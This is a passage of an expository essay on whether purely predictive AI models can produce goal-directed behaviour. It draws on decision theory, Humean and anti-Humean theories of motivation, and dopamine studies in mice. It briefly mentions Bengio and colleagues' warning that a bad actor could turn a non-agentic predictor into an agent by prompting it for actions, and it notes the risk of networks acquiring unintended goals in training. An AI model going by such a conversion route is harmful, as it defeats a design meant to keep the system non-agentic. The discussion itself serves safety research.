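# Can a Purely Predictive Model Act? Prediction, Preference and Goal-Directed Behaviour

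## What the question asks

A predictive model assigns probabilities to events. A weather model might give a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the software behind a phone keyboard estimates which word is likely to come next. Some predictive models also estimate what would follow from a possible action, such as the chance that a patient would recover on each of two drugs. In all these cases the output is a set of probabilities, which does not rank recovery as better than illness or dry weather as better than wet.

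The question is whether a purely predictive model can produce behaviour that pursues goals. Philosophers have long disputed a related question, whether belief alone can move a person to act or whether some desire is also needed. AI researchers took up a version of this dispute because large language models are first trained to predict text, and because some researchers hope to build very capable systems that only predict. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out one such plan at LawZero, an AI safety organisation. It compares prediction without preference to the laws of physics, under which gravity pulls an apple down in the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree.

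### Predictors and policies

Two kinds of predictive model matter most here. The first, a next-token predictor, takes a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually followed. To get the probability of a longer passage, the model's probabilities for each successive token are multiplied together. If "the" has probability 0.2 after some text, and "kitchen" has probability 0.05 after that text plus "the", then "the kitchen" has probability 0.01.

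A world model predicts how an environment changes, but the term is used loosely. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robots, reports continuing disagreement over whether a world model has to generate video and whether its predictions have to depend on actions. The common ground is that it should capture how an environment behaves and how actions affect it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes action-conditioned models from unconditioned ones. An action-conditioned model gives p(o | h, a), the probability of the next observation o given the history h and the current action a. An unconditioned model leaves out the current action and gives p(o | h), which makes it cheaper to train because ordinary video is enough. However, its forecasts average over whatever the people or machines in the footage tended to do, so it has no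 separate forecasts for turning left and turning right.

A policy selects actions. In Zhu's definition it is a rule that takes the history and a task, g, and returns probabilities of actions, π(a | h, g). Written like that, a policy looks like one more prediction, and mathematically it is one. Zhu splits the joint probability of an action and its result into two factors:

p(o, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o | h, a, g)

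The factor π is a policy and the other factor is a world model. Suppose a log lists a task, followed by alternating observations and actions. A next-token predictor trained on such logs learns both factors by the same method. One network can therefore predict both what someone will do and what will happen as a result. Turning a predicted action into an actual one takes a further step, such as sampling from the predicted probabilities.

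Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy to maximise expected total reward, whether or not the resulting behaviour resembles anything in earlier data. Designers supply a reward function, which returns a number for an action in a situation, and training makes actions more likely when they were followed by higher reward.

Chatbots combine these methods. Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, and then post-train it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual two stages. Supervised fine-tuning keeps next-token prediction as the objective but changes the data to good examples of instructions with responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, and developers fit a reward model to the rankings and train the language model to score well on it. *Select and Improve* (2026)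 compares the two objectives. Fine-tuning maximises log π(y | x), the log-probability of an example response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of R(x, y), a score for whatever response the model produces. The fine-tuning objective has no term that scores responses, although someone did choose the examples.

The reinforcement stage starts from the base model. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a constraint keeps the new policy close to that model, so one can understand post-training as shifting probability among outputs that the base model already gave some probability.

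### What counts as a ranking

An evaluative ordering, or ranking for short, orders outcomes as better or worse. Decision theorists define it with a relation, A ≽ B, which means that A is at least as good as B, and they impose two conditions:

- Completeness: for any outcomes A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A is strictly better than B when A ≽ B (A is at least as good as B) holds and B ≽ A does not. When both hold, A and B tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) classes preferences as evaluations, which concern value, and distinguishes them from concepts that concern fact. Philosophers draw a related distinction between belief and desire, which they call direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire.

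A utility function represents a ranking by giving each outcome a number, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states this theorem and the definitions above. So far the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, so utilities of 1 and 0 represent the same ranking of two outcomes as 50 and −3.

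Ranking outcomes is not enough to compare options that involve chance. If one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, their averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now has the higher average. The numbers therefore also have to measure how far apart the outcomes lie. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to get such numbers from attitudes to lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. That places Bangkok three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. These numbers are called utilities, and the expected utility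 of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility.

An ordering can count as a ranking without being complete. Many people could not say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and someone who knows which of five objects she wants does not need to rank the other four. A partial ordering compares some pairs and leaves others open, and it can still settle a choice. If A is strictly better than B, A gets the higher number, but a higher number does not show that an outcome is better, because the ordering may leave that pair open.

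A relation on which every outcome ties with every other is complete and transitive, so it satisfies the formal definition of a ranking, but it favours no action over any other. Leonard Savage, who built one of the standard theories of rational choice, needed a separate axiom to require at least one strict preference. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same requirement central to their account of goal-directedness, in which a goal-directed agent breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. For the question here, a ranking must therefore place at least one outcome strictly above another.

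### The corridor

A small example will serve throughout. A robot stands in a corridor and can go left or right. An action-conditioned world model gives these probabilities:

| Action | Food | No food |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Go right | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Even an exactly correct table does not settle which way the robot should go. If food is worth 1 and no food 0, going left has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and going right has 0.2, so the robot should go left. But someone who has to keep an animal from eating before surgery might value no food at 1 and food at 0. The same table then gives left an expected utility of 0.1 and right 0.8, so the robot should go right.

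The exact utilities, 1 and 0, do not matter much. The expected utility of left minus that of right is 0.7 × (u(food) − u(no food)), which is positive if food ranks higher than no food, negative if it ranks lower, and zero if they tie. A ranking is therefore enough to choose a direction when there are only two outcomes. If there were a third, such as half a portion, the distances between utilities could also matter.

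### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a predictor can act may have any of these in mind:

1. Can a predictive model emit behaviour at all?
2. Can that behaviour be goal-directed?
3. Does the system then have a goal of its own?

A system needs very little to produce behaviour. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use the word "affordances" for the extent of a system's possible actions, much of which depends on what people connect the system to. For example, the corridor model can move the robot if someone connects it to the motor with the rule "turn left if there is a 9 anywhere in the table".

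With the current table, the robot goes left and finds food nine times in ten. But goal-directed behaviour, as the term is used here, tends to bring about a particular outcome and also changes its means when circumstances change. If the food is moved so that the probability of finding it is 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right, the table still contains a 9, so the robot still turns left and finds food only one time in five. A rule that chose the side with the higher probability of food would have sent it right.

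It is harder to say what counts as having a goal of one's own. A hungry person who reads the table and walks left has a goal, and the table helps her reach it. If she is replaced by a robot running a few lines of code that look up both food probabilities in the model and choose the larger, the robot also gets food and adjusts when the food moves. But it is unclear whether the goal belongs to the model, the code, the two together, or only the engineer who wrote "food" into the rule. This is partly because theorists disagree about what a preference is. On the revealed preference view, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose, so a robot that reliably goes after food has a preference for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices.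 On that view, behaviour is evidence of a preference but can mislead.

The three questions can have different answers for the same model. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model that has learned only the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor. They also note that sampling text from such a model often produces agentic behaviour, because humans are agents and the text imitates them. This behaviour is therefore compatible with their claim, which does not show that the behaviour is harmless or aimless.

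### Where a ranking can enter

When a system built on a predictor does pursue something, there are three places to look for the ranking.

One is the training signal. A reward of 1 for food and 0 for no food is a ranking that the designers wrote down, and people's comparisons of chatbot responses are a ranking that the designers collected. A training signal can also introduce a preference without rewards. Fornasiere and colleagues compare two classifiers (models that sort cases into classes). They count the one trained on the ordinary log-likelihood of what it observes as free of preference, but they say that the other, which puts double weight on one class, has a preference. In the corridor, if errors count double when food turns up, the forecast that minimises the expected penalty is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the true probability of food. The model would then put the probability of food at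 about 0.95 on the left and 0.33 on the right. One could object that this weighting ranks errors and gives little information about which outcomes are better, but it does shift the forecast towards food for a reason other than evidence.

The learned parameters can also encode a ranking. After reinforcement learning, the robot may run with no reward function, and the network gives "left" a probability of 0.99. Some networks store explicit estimates of how much reward each situation leads to. Others map observations directly to actions, and any ranking they contain is only implicit. Parameters could conceivably also come to encode a ranking that nobody put into the training signal. Fornasiere and colleagues treat this as the main difficulty for their design, since they have to ensure that the network does not acquire goals during training.

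The last place a goal can come from is the procedure or prompt around the model. In one planning method that Zhu describes, a program searches through sequences of actions for the one whose predicted result is closest to a goal. The world model supplies the predictions, and the goal comes from outside the model. A prompt can also supply a goal. Bengio and colleagues warn that a bad actor could turn their proposed non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and then feeding it the observations that follow each action.

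A commercial chatbot with tools may have a ranking in all three places, which makes it a poor test case. The corridor robot is a clearer one because its ranking is in a few lines of code. Someone who counts a ranking anywhere in the system will deny that anything purely predictive fetched the food, because the code ranked food above no food, while someone who looks only at the model's parameters can say that a model without a ranking produced goal-directed behaviour. People disagree mainly about which of these places count, although a few reject the search for a separate ranking and think that certain beliefs or expectations can move an agent by themselves.

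## The Humean view: belief moves no one without desire

According to the Humean theory of motivation, action requires both a desire for something and a belief about how to get it, so a belief or an expectation cannot move an agent by itself. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, gives the everyday reason for this view, which is that two people with exactly the same beliefs may act very differently if they want different things. If the theory holds for every kind of agent, a purely predictive model has at most the beliefs that action requires and lacks the desires.

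The theory is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he set out to prove that reason alone never moves the will and can never oppose a passion, his word for emotions and desires alike. He began with abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, so the arithmetic only serves a purpose he already has. Reasoning about causes is closer to action, but Hume thought it too only directs an impulse that comes from elsewhere. People feel drawn to an object, or repelled by it, because they expect pleasure or pain from it. The feeling then spreads to whatever they learn would cause or prevent the object. If they care about neither the cause nor the effect, the connection between the two cannot concern them. The table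 for the robot in the corridor contains this kind of connection, so on Hume's view it would not move someone who does not care about food.

Hume argues that reason alone cannot produce action, and he concludes that it cannot oppose a passion either. Only an opposing impulse can restrain a passion, and if reason had such an impulse of its own, it could produce action alone. He therefore writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

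Hume also argued from the nature of passions. He thought that being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, represents nothing. Only representations can be true or false, so reason cannot contradict a passion. A passion is unreasonable only when it comes with a false belief, either that something exists or that some means will work. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it is not. Without a false belief, Hume thought, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Later Humeans often drop the premise that passions represent nothing, since a desire for rain seems to be as much about rain as a belief that it is raining. But they still hold that belief guides action only when a desire supplies the motivation.

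People often act without feeling much, for example when they pay a bill, which might seem to count against Hume's view. Hume answered that calm passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, produce so little emotion that people mistake them for reason, and that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a Humean who infers a passion from an action cannot then use that action as evidence that passions cause actions.

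### Desires as causes

The modern form of the view owes a lot to Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). Davidson held that someone who acts for a reason has a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include wants, urges, moral views and social conventions. A person can have a pro attitude towards an action without judging it worth doing. For example, a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think, even when he gives in, that it would be worth it.

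Davidson's best-known example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are all descriptions of one action. His wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but it does not give him a reason for alerting the prowler. A predictive model could give a probability for each of these effects, but picking out the one he intended requires the pro attitude, here his desire for the light to be on.

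Davidson also argued that the belief and the pro attitude must cause the action. A person can have a reason to do something, do it, and still not do it for that reason. Someone who wants more exercise may walk to work only because the buses are on strike. So finding a ranking that fits everything a system does is not enough by itself to show that the ranking produced the behaviour.

Causation is not quite enough either. Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson gave only necessary conditions for intentional action, and cites a case from one of Davidson's later essays. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not do it intentionally. They have to cause it in the right way,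 which has proved hard to specify.

### Direction of fit

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argued from direction of fit that the extra ingredient must be a desire. An example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the idea. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and changing the record corrects it.

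Beliefs resemble the detective's list and desires resemble the shopper's. Smith turned the comparison into a claim about what happens when someone perceives that things are not as the state has them. In the wording that Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, quotes, a belief that p tends to go out of existence in the presence of a perception that not p. A desire that p tends to endure, and it disposes the person to bring it about that p. His argument then runs:

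1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.
4. So having a motivating reason involves desiring.

A motivating reason explains what someone does, whether or not it justifies it. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the example of a person who keeps standing on someone's foot. He has a good reason to get off, but his desire to hurt the other person, together with his belief that this hurts, explains why he stays. It is hard to give such an explanation without mentioning what he was trying to achieve, so premise 1 looks safe. Premise 2 is plausible too, since people do not usually respond to an unmet goal by deciding that they have already met it.

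Most of the dispute is about premise 3, specifically whether a belief could also be a state that the world must fit. Smith argued that such a state would be incoherent, because when the person perceived that not p, it would tend both to disappear and to endure. Holton and Bromwich both point out that this follows only if both directions of fit concern the same p. Someone who believes that racism is wrong would give up that belief if she met a decisive reason against it, and meanwhile the belief may dispose her to reduce racism. It does not dispose her to make it true that racism is wrong, so the two dispositions have different objects and do not conflict.

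Smith's second argument was that if some moral beliefs were also desires, the belief and the desire could never occur separately, yet depressed people seem to keep their moral views and lose all motivation to act on them. Bromwich objects that Smith only asserts this, and cites studies in which depression also distorts how people think. Holton concludes that Smith can only appeal to simplicity and say that we should not posit two-way states because they explain nothing that ordinary beliefs and desires do not. Philip Pettit had already replied to Smith in the same journal within the year, arguing in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's arguments do not settle the issue in the Humeans' favour.

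These objections seem right, but they leave Smith with a weaker conclusion that is still useful. A state is not a goal just because it changes to match the evidence. When food repeatedly fails to appear on the left as forecast, and training lowers the predicted probability, the forecast behaves like the detective's list. But this correction does not rule out that the same internal state also disposes the system to bring about something else.

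### The same division in decision theory

Decision theorists arrived at a similar pair by a different route. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. He began with a person's preferences among acts. If those preferences satisfy his axioms, he proved, there is a single probability function P over states, and a utility function u over outcomes, such that the person prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher value of

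EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), attached both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, including the proposition that one performs a given act. For an agent who cares only about the outcome o, the value of act a is then

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o).

An action-conditioned world model supplies p(o | a), and something else has to supply u(o).

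In the corridor, swapping the utilities of food and no food reversed the robot's choice. With any number of acts and outcomes, negating every utility while keeping the probabilities fixed reverses the ranking of acts. This is because Σ p(o | a) × (−u(o)) = −EU(a), so each act's expected utility changes sign. Suppose the corridor robot can also stay where it is, with a 0.5 chance that someone brings it food. With food at 1 and no food at 0, the expected utilities are 0.9 for left, 0.5 for staying and 0.2 for right. Negating the utilities gives −0.9 for left, −0.5 for staying and −0.2 for right, so right is now best and left is worst.

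Unlike claims about passions, this is arithmetic, so it applies to machines as well as to people. As a defence of Hume, though, it is limited because it assumes that the agent chooses by expected utility, and a robot that turns left whenever its table contains a 9 does not. Davidson's point about causes also applies, since Savage's theorem shows that a person's preferences fit a probability function and a utility function, but not that two separate states inside the person produced them. An anti-Humean can also accept all the mathematics and say that u records how good the agent believes each outcome to be. A well-known result by David Lewis challenges this proposal and is best discussed with the anti-Humean view.

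### Minds that never act

On Smith's account, a desire is a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) challenges this with a thought experiment about the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they take a deep interest in the local weather, hoping for sun and feeling disappointed when clouds come. But they cannot behave in any way, and Strawson stipulates that they do not even have dispositions to behave. This makes them unlike paralysed people, who would move if they could.

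If the Weather Watchers are possible, a mind can believe, feel and even want things without any tendency to act, so wanting cannot consist in such a tendency. That would count against Smith's account of desire and against attempts to define the mind through behaviour. A defender of the account could reply that the story only seems coherent, and that a hope which would not move its owner to act under any circumstances is not a desire, whatever it feels like.

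However, the case does not count against the Humean claim that action needs desire. A counterexample would be a creature that acted without desire, whereas the Weather Watchers have desires but never act. Strawson's story also leaves open whether a Weather Watcher that predicted the weather perfectly but did not care about it would ever go anywhere if it became able to move. Still, the case does give a reason not to treat the absence of behaviour as proof that a mind has no preferences.

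### Mice that starve beside food

Experiments on mice give some idea of what happens when motivation fails in an animal. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, switched off the gene for an enzyme that mice need to make dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. They then restored the enzyme in the cells that make noradrenaline, another messenger, so that the mice lacked only dopamine. The mice were born at the expected rate, but a few weeks later they became inactive and stopped feeding, although the neurons that usually release dopamine and their connections looked normal. Within minutes of an injection of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, they became more active and ate more than ordinary mice.

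Without treatment, these mice die at about three to four weeks. Palmiter (2008) reports in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* that a daily dose of L-dopa keeps them alive, and that each dose restores activity and feeding for about ten hours. The review *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that restoring dopamine to just 10 per cent of its normal level in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, is enough for normal feeding and survival.

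An experiment in *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004) makes it less likely that the mice simply fail to register that they need food. The researchers gave the mice insulin, or a compound called 2-DG, so that their cells ran short of glucose. The mice's blood sugar responded in a broadly normal way, so their bodies detected the shortage, but unlike ordinary mice they did not eat. Their recovery within a few minutes of receiving L-dopa also suggests that they had not forgotten what food is, since they had little time to relearn it.

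However, dopamine-deficient mice still strongly prefer sugar water to plain water, according to the review *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*. Researchers who separate "liking" from "wanting" take this to mean that the animals still like food but have lost the process that makes them go after it. If so, a starving mouse still ranks some outcomes above others. The loss of wanting may also be only partial. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* (2017), researchers recorded the mice during the first six hours of darkness, when mice are active. Even 72 hours after their last dose of L-dopa, the mice started feeding about as often as ordinary mice, and for about as long, though they ate significantly less. The researchers concluded that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat. They had to offer a soft gel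 because the mice struggled with hard pellets, so some of the starvation may come from difficulty in eating rather than a lack of desire.

### Patients who act only when prompted

Some people with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain have what neurologists call auto-activation deficit. Left alone, they may do nothing for hours, but they respond when asked to do something. In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and colleagues compared 13 of these patients with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were off their medication. In one task, the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, participants could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed.

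The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions about as well as the Parkinson's group, and their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, responded to the money about as much. But unlike the Parkinson's group, they did not squeeze harder when they could win more money. The researchers concluded that the damage had disconnected movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards. The groups were small and the comparison group was also ill, but weakness or a failure to understand the task would not easily explain the pattern.

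These patients partly support the Humean view, since they knew that squeezing would win money and the knowledge did not move them. But they also seem to have valued the money to some degree, and that did not move them either. They may have lacked the link between evaluation and movement. The experiment also does not show why they squeezed when told to. They may have wanted to comply, in which case a desire still moved them, or an instruction may be able to trigger an action without any desire.

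Even the cleanest version of such evidence would support the Humean theory only for animals built like us. In a mouse or a person, a dopamine-dependent system helps turn what the animal knows into what it does, and damage to that system shows that this kind of brain needs it. A robot whose motor runs directly off its forecasts has no such system. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, likewise defends the theory only as a truth about human beings, and thinks it is not a necessary truth.

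### Is the theory empty?

Within that limit, Sinhababu defends a stronger theory than Smith's, in two parts. The first is that action always requires a desire, and the only other mental state it ever requires is a belief about means. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. Smith does not accept the second part. In his later work, someone can come to believe that she would want a thing if she were fully rational, and this belief can give her a new desire for it. Sinhababu thinks this makes reason the master of the passions rather than their slave.

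If he is right, and if the same is true of machines, a predictor could not reason its way to a goal, however good its forecasts became. But the theory restricts only reasoning, and people also acquire desires in other ways, such as by going through puberty. Training that adjusts a network's parameters is not reasoning by the network, so it could produce a desire without contradicting the theory.

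The most damaging objection to the Humean theory is that it is true only because of how Humeans use the word "desire". If a desire is any state that causes action when combined with a belief about means, every action involves one. If a desire has to be more like what people ordinarily call wanting, the theory makes a substantial claim, but critics such as G. F. Schueler and Thomas Scanlon think that claim is false. Holton raises the same objection to Davidson's catch-all term "pro attitude". He cites Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. It is unclear whether this man wants the radios on. Intentions are also a difficult case, because they plausibly motivate people but are under our control in a way that desires are not.

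Sinhababu replies by describing in detail what desires do, so that the theory can be tested. A desire motivates action, and does so more strongly when the person thinks the action is more likely to work. It brings pleasure when the desired thing starts to look more likely and displeasure when it starts to look less likely. It also directs attention, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie rather than the grain of the table. Vivid images strengthen it. There are two kinds of desire, positive desires and aversions. A thwarted positive desire feels like disappointment, whereas the prospect of failing to avoid something, such as missing a flight, feels like anxiety. The theory would make false predictions if people regularly acted without any of these signs. Sinhababu argues that they do not, and that his account predicts even the feelings that accompany acting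 from duty.

This answers the charge of emptiness, at least for people, but it also ties the theory closely to human psychology. The corridor robot that looks up both probabilities of food and picks the larger one feels no disappointment when the food is gone. By Sinhababu's standard it has no desire, yet it fetches food and changes direction when the food moves. On the weak reading, the line of code that compares the two probabilities is a desire by definition, and so is the rule that looks for a 9. Theories that treat desires as a kind of prediction, as active inference does, face the same problem, and some Humeans have challenged them over it.

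A reading between these two suits machines better. On this reading, goal-directed behaviour requires something in the system that ranks one outcome above another and steers what the system does. This requires no feelings, and it isn't true by definition of everything that moves. The rule about the 9 moves the robot without ranking any outcomes, so the resulting behaviour is not goal-directed. An opponent would have to describe a system that reliably changes its means to reach an outcome although nothing in it ranks that outcome above the others, or show that a belief can do the ranking.

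## The anti-Humean view: beliefs about value can move us

Anti-Humeans think a belief can do the ranking. They usually mean a belief about value or reasons, such as the belief that keeping a promise would be good or that a friend's distress is a reason to stay. They say that someone who holds such a belief can act on it without a separate desire.

David Lewis was a Humean, but he gave his opponents a good example in *Desire as belief* (1988; reprinted 1999). A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replied that some desires are warm, so that the prospect of satisfying them gives you pleasure, and others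 are cold. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold. This reply resembles Hume's appeal to calm passions and has the same weakness, since the main evidence for the cold desire is that you voted for Meane.

### Prudence, virtue and reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that anyone who acts intentionally has some desire to do what she does. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over a person. Others are motivated, which means that she has them for a reason, as when she finds the fridge empty and wants to go shopping. Her reason for wanting to shop involves another desire, but Nagel thought that the reason for a motivated desire need not. In a passage that Bromwich quotes, he writes that his having the desire "simply follows from the fact that these considerations motivate me". The desire is then a logical consequence of his being motivated, not a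 cause of it.

Nagel's main case was prudence. Suppose a woman has no toothache now but knows she will be in pain next week unless she books a dentist today. A Humean has to say that she books because she now desires her future comfort. On this view, if she lacked that desire, she would have no reason to book, even if she were certain that next week she would badly wish she had. Nagel found this hard to believe. He thought a prudent person sees next week as being as real a part of her life as today, and therefore treats a reason she will have then as a reason to prepare now.

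The woman's prudence starts from a forecast that pain is 90 per cent likely, but she also believes that she will have a reason to avoid it. A predictive model, such as one on a dentist's computer, could make the same forecast without any belief about reasons.

John McDowell argued in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978) and "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that a virtuous person sees a situation differently from other people. For example, a kind person on her way to a party might notice that a friend is miserable and would like company. She sees the friend's need as what matters, and the attractions of the party do not even count as reasons against helping. McDowell agreed that she wants to help, but he thought that we credit her with this desire because of how she sees the situation, so the desire is not a separate addition to her way of seeing it.

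The obvious objection is that someone else could notice exactly the same things and still go to the party. McDowell answered that this person does not fully share the kind person's view of the situation. That could be right, but it is difficult to check. If going to the party is enough to show that someone saw the situation differently, no case could count against the theory.

Jonathan Dancy and Thomas Scanlon explain motivation primarily in terms of reasons. In *Practical Reality* (2000), Dancy held that what moves a person is normally something about the world, such as her friend's being upset, rather than a fact about her own mind. If you ask her why she stayed, she will talk about her friend. Dancy took desiring something to be a state of being motivated, which the person's reasons explain. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that taking something to be a reason explains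 most of what philosophers use desire to explain. A thirsty man has a dry throat, believes that a drink would help, and takes the relief to count in favour of drinking. If he did not see the relief as a reason to drink, his urge would be like that of the man who switches on every radio he finds.

Friedrich (2013), in *Belief and Motivation*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether a belief can make it rational to be motivated. He argues that it can, because rationality requires people to be motivated to do whatever they believe they have most reason to do. They can meet this requirement by exercising their capacity for rational agency. A Humean might answer that this capacity is just a standing desire to do what one has most reason to do. Either way, the belief is about what there is most reason to do, and a table of food probabilities contains no such belief.

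### Besires and ordinary beliefs

J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986 for a single state that is both belief-like and desire-like. A besire that helping is right would respond to evidence, as beliefs do, and also dispose a person to help. Smith aimed his direction-of-fit argument partly at such states. Bromwich replies that if anti-Humeans are right, besires are the moral beliefs that everyone already has, not a strange new kind of mental state.

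She also thinks that every belief can motivate, not just moral beliefs. Her argument starts from what it takes to believe something. Suppose Margot is said to believe that flatback turtles are an endangered species of marine turtle. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, she replies, with no wish to mislead, that she didn't realise any marine turtles were dying out. When an article contradicts it, she isn't surprised. It is hard to see how she believes it at all.

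Bromwich concludes that a person believes p only if she would say yes when asked whether p, all else being equal. For example, David believes the knives and forks are on the table, Carole asks whether they are, and he says yes. A Humean will add that he wanted to answer honestly. Bromwich thinks it is enough that he did not want to deceive or ignore her. Both accounts explain his answer, so at this point she calls the contest a tie.

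Bromwich tries to break it by imagining that David says nothing. A Humean could explain his silence by saying that he had the belief but no desire either way. She finds this odd, because we would expect him to have a positive motive for keeping quiet, such as wanting to give Carole the silent treatment. Perhaps people have a standing desire to cooperate in conversation, but she doubts that a three-year-old who admits to having jam on her hands has such a sophisticated desire. She also cites Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people who notice a conflict between their beliefs feel uncomfortable and try to reduce it, much as they would try to reduce hunger.

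These tiebreakers are weak. A three-year-old could want something simpler, such as pleasing the person asking. And a drive to get rid of an unpleasant feeling sounds a lot like a desire, so Festinger's theory fits the Humean view at least as well.

Even if Bromwich is right, her argument does not show that a belief can supply a goal. In another of her examples, Mary believes that there is a fire in the kitchen, which disposes her to act as if there were one. She could call the fire brigade, smother the flames or jump up and down screaming, and Bromwich accepts that Mary needs further beliefs or desires to settle which she does. An arsonist with the same belief might just watch. So believing that there is a fire does not involve ranking a house that survives above one that burns down, though believing that it would be good if the house survived might.

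### Lewis's argument

If beliefs about what is good can motivate us as desires do, the two should be systematically connected in some way. Lewis formulated the simplest version of this connection, which he called Desire as Belief, on which a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He then used decision theory to argue that this is impossible.

Let A be a proposition, such as "Meane gets the job", and let G be the proposition that it would be good if A were true. C is the person's credence, or degree of belief, and V(A) is how strongly she desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Desire as Belief is the equation

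V(A) = C(G).

Lewis's original proof was complicated, and he gave a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* (1996; reprinted 1999). With the steps spelled out as Williams (2010) does in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, it runs:

1. The value of A is an average over all the complete ways w that the world could be, weighted by how likely each is given A. So V(A) = Σ C(w | A) × u(w), where u(w) is the value of w.
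2. Suppose the person learns that A is true. Her new credences are her old credences given A. The sum in step 1 already used credences given A, so if the values u(w) stay fixed, V(A) does not change.
3. Desire as Belief applies to every rational state of mind, so it applies before and after she learns A. Before, V(A) = C(G). Afterwards, V(A) = C(G | A).
4. Since V(A) has not changed, C(G | A) = C(G). In other words, A and G are independent: supposing that A is true makes no difference to how likely it is that A would be good.
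5. The same reasoning applies to any rational state of mind, so A and G must remain independent whatever she learns.

But they do not remain independent. Suppose you give a credence of 0.5 to Meane's getting the job and 0.5 to its being good if Meane got it, and treat the two as independent. There are four possibilities with a credence of 1/4 each. A colleague you trust then tells you that either Meane gets the job or the department misses a good appointment. In other words, at least one of A and G is true. This rules out one possibility and leaves the others equally likely:

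| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
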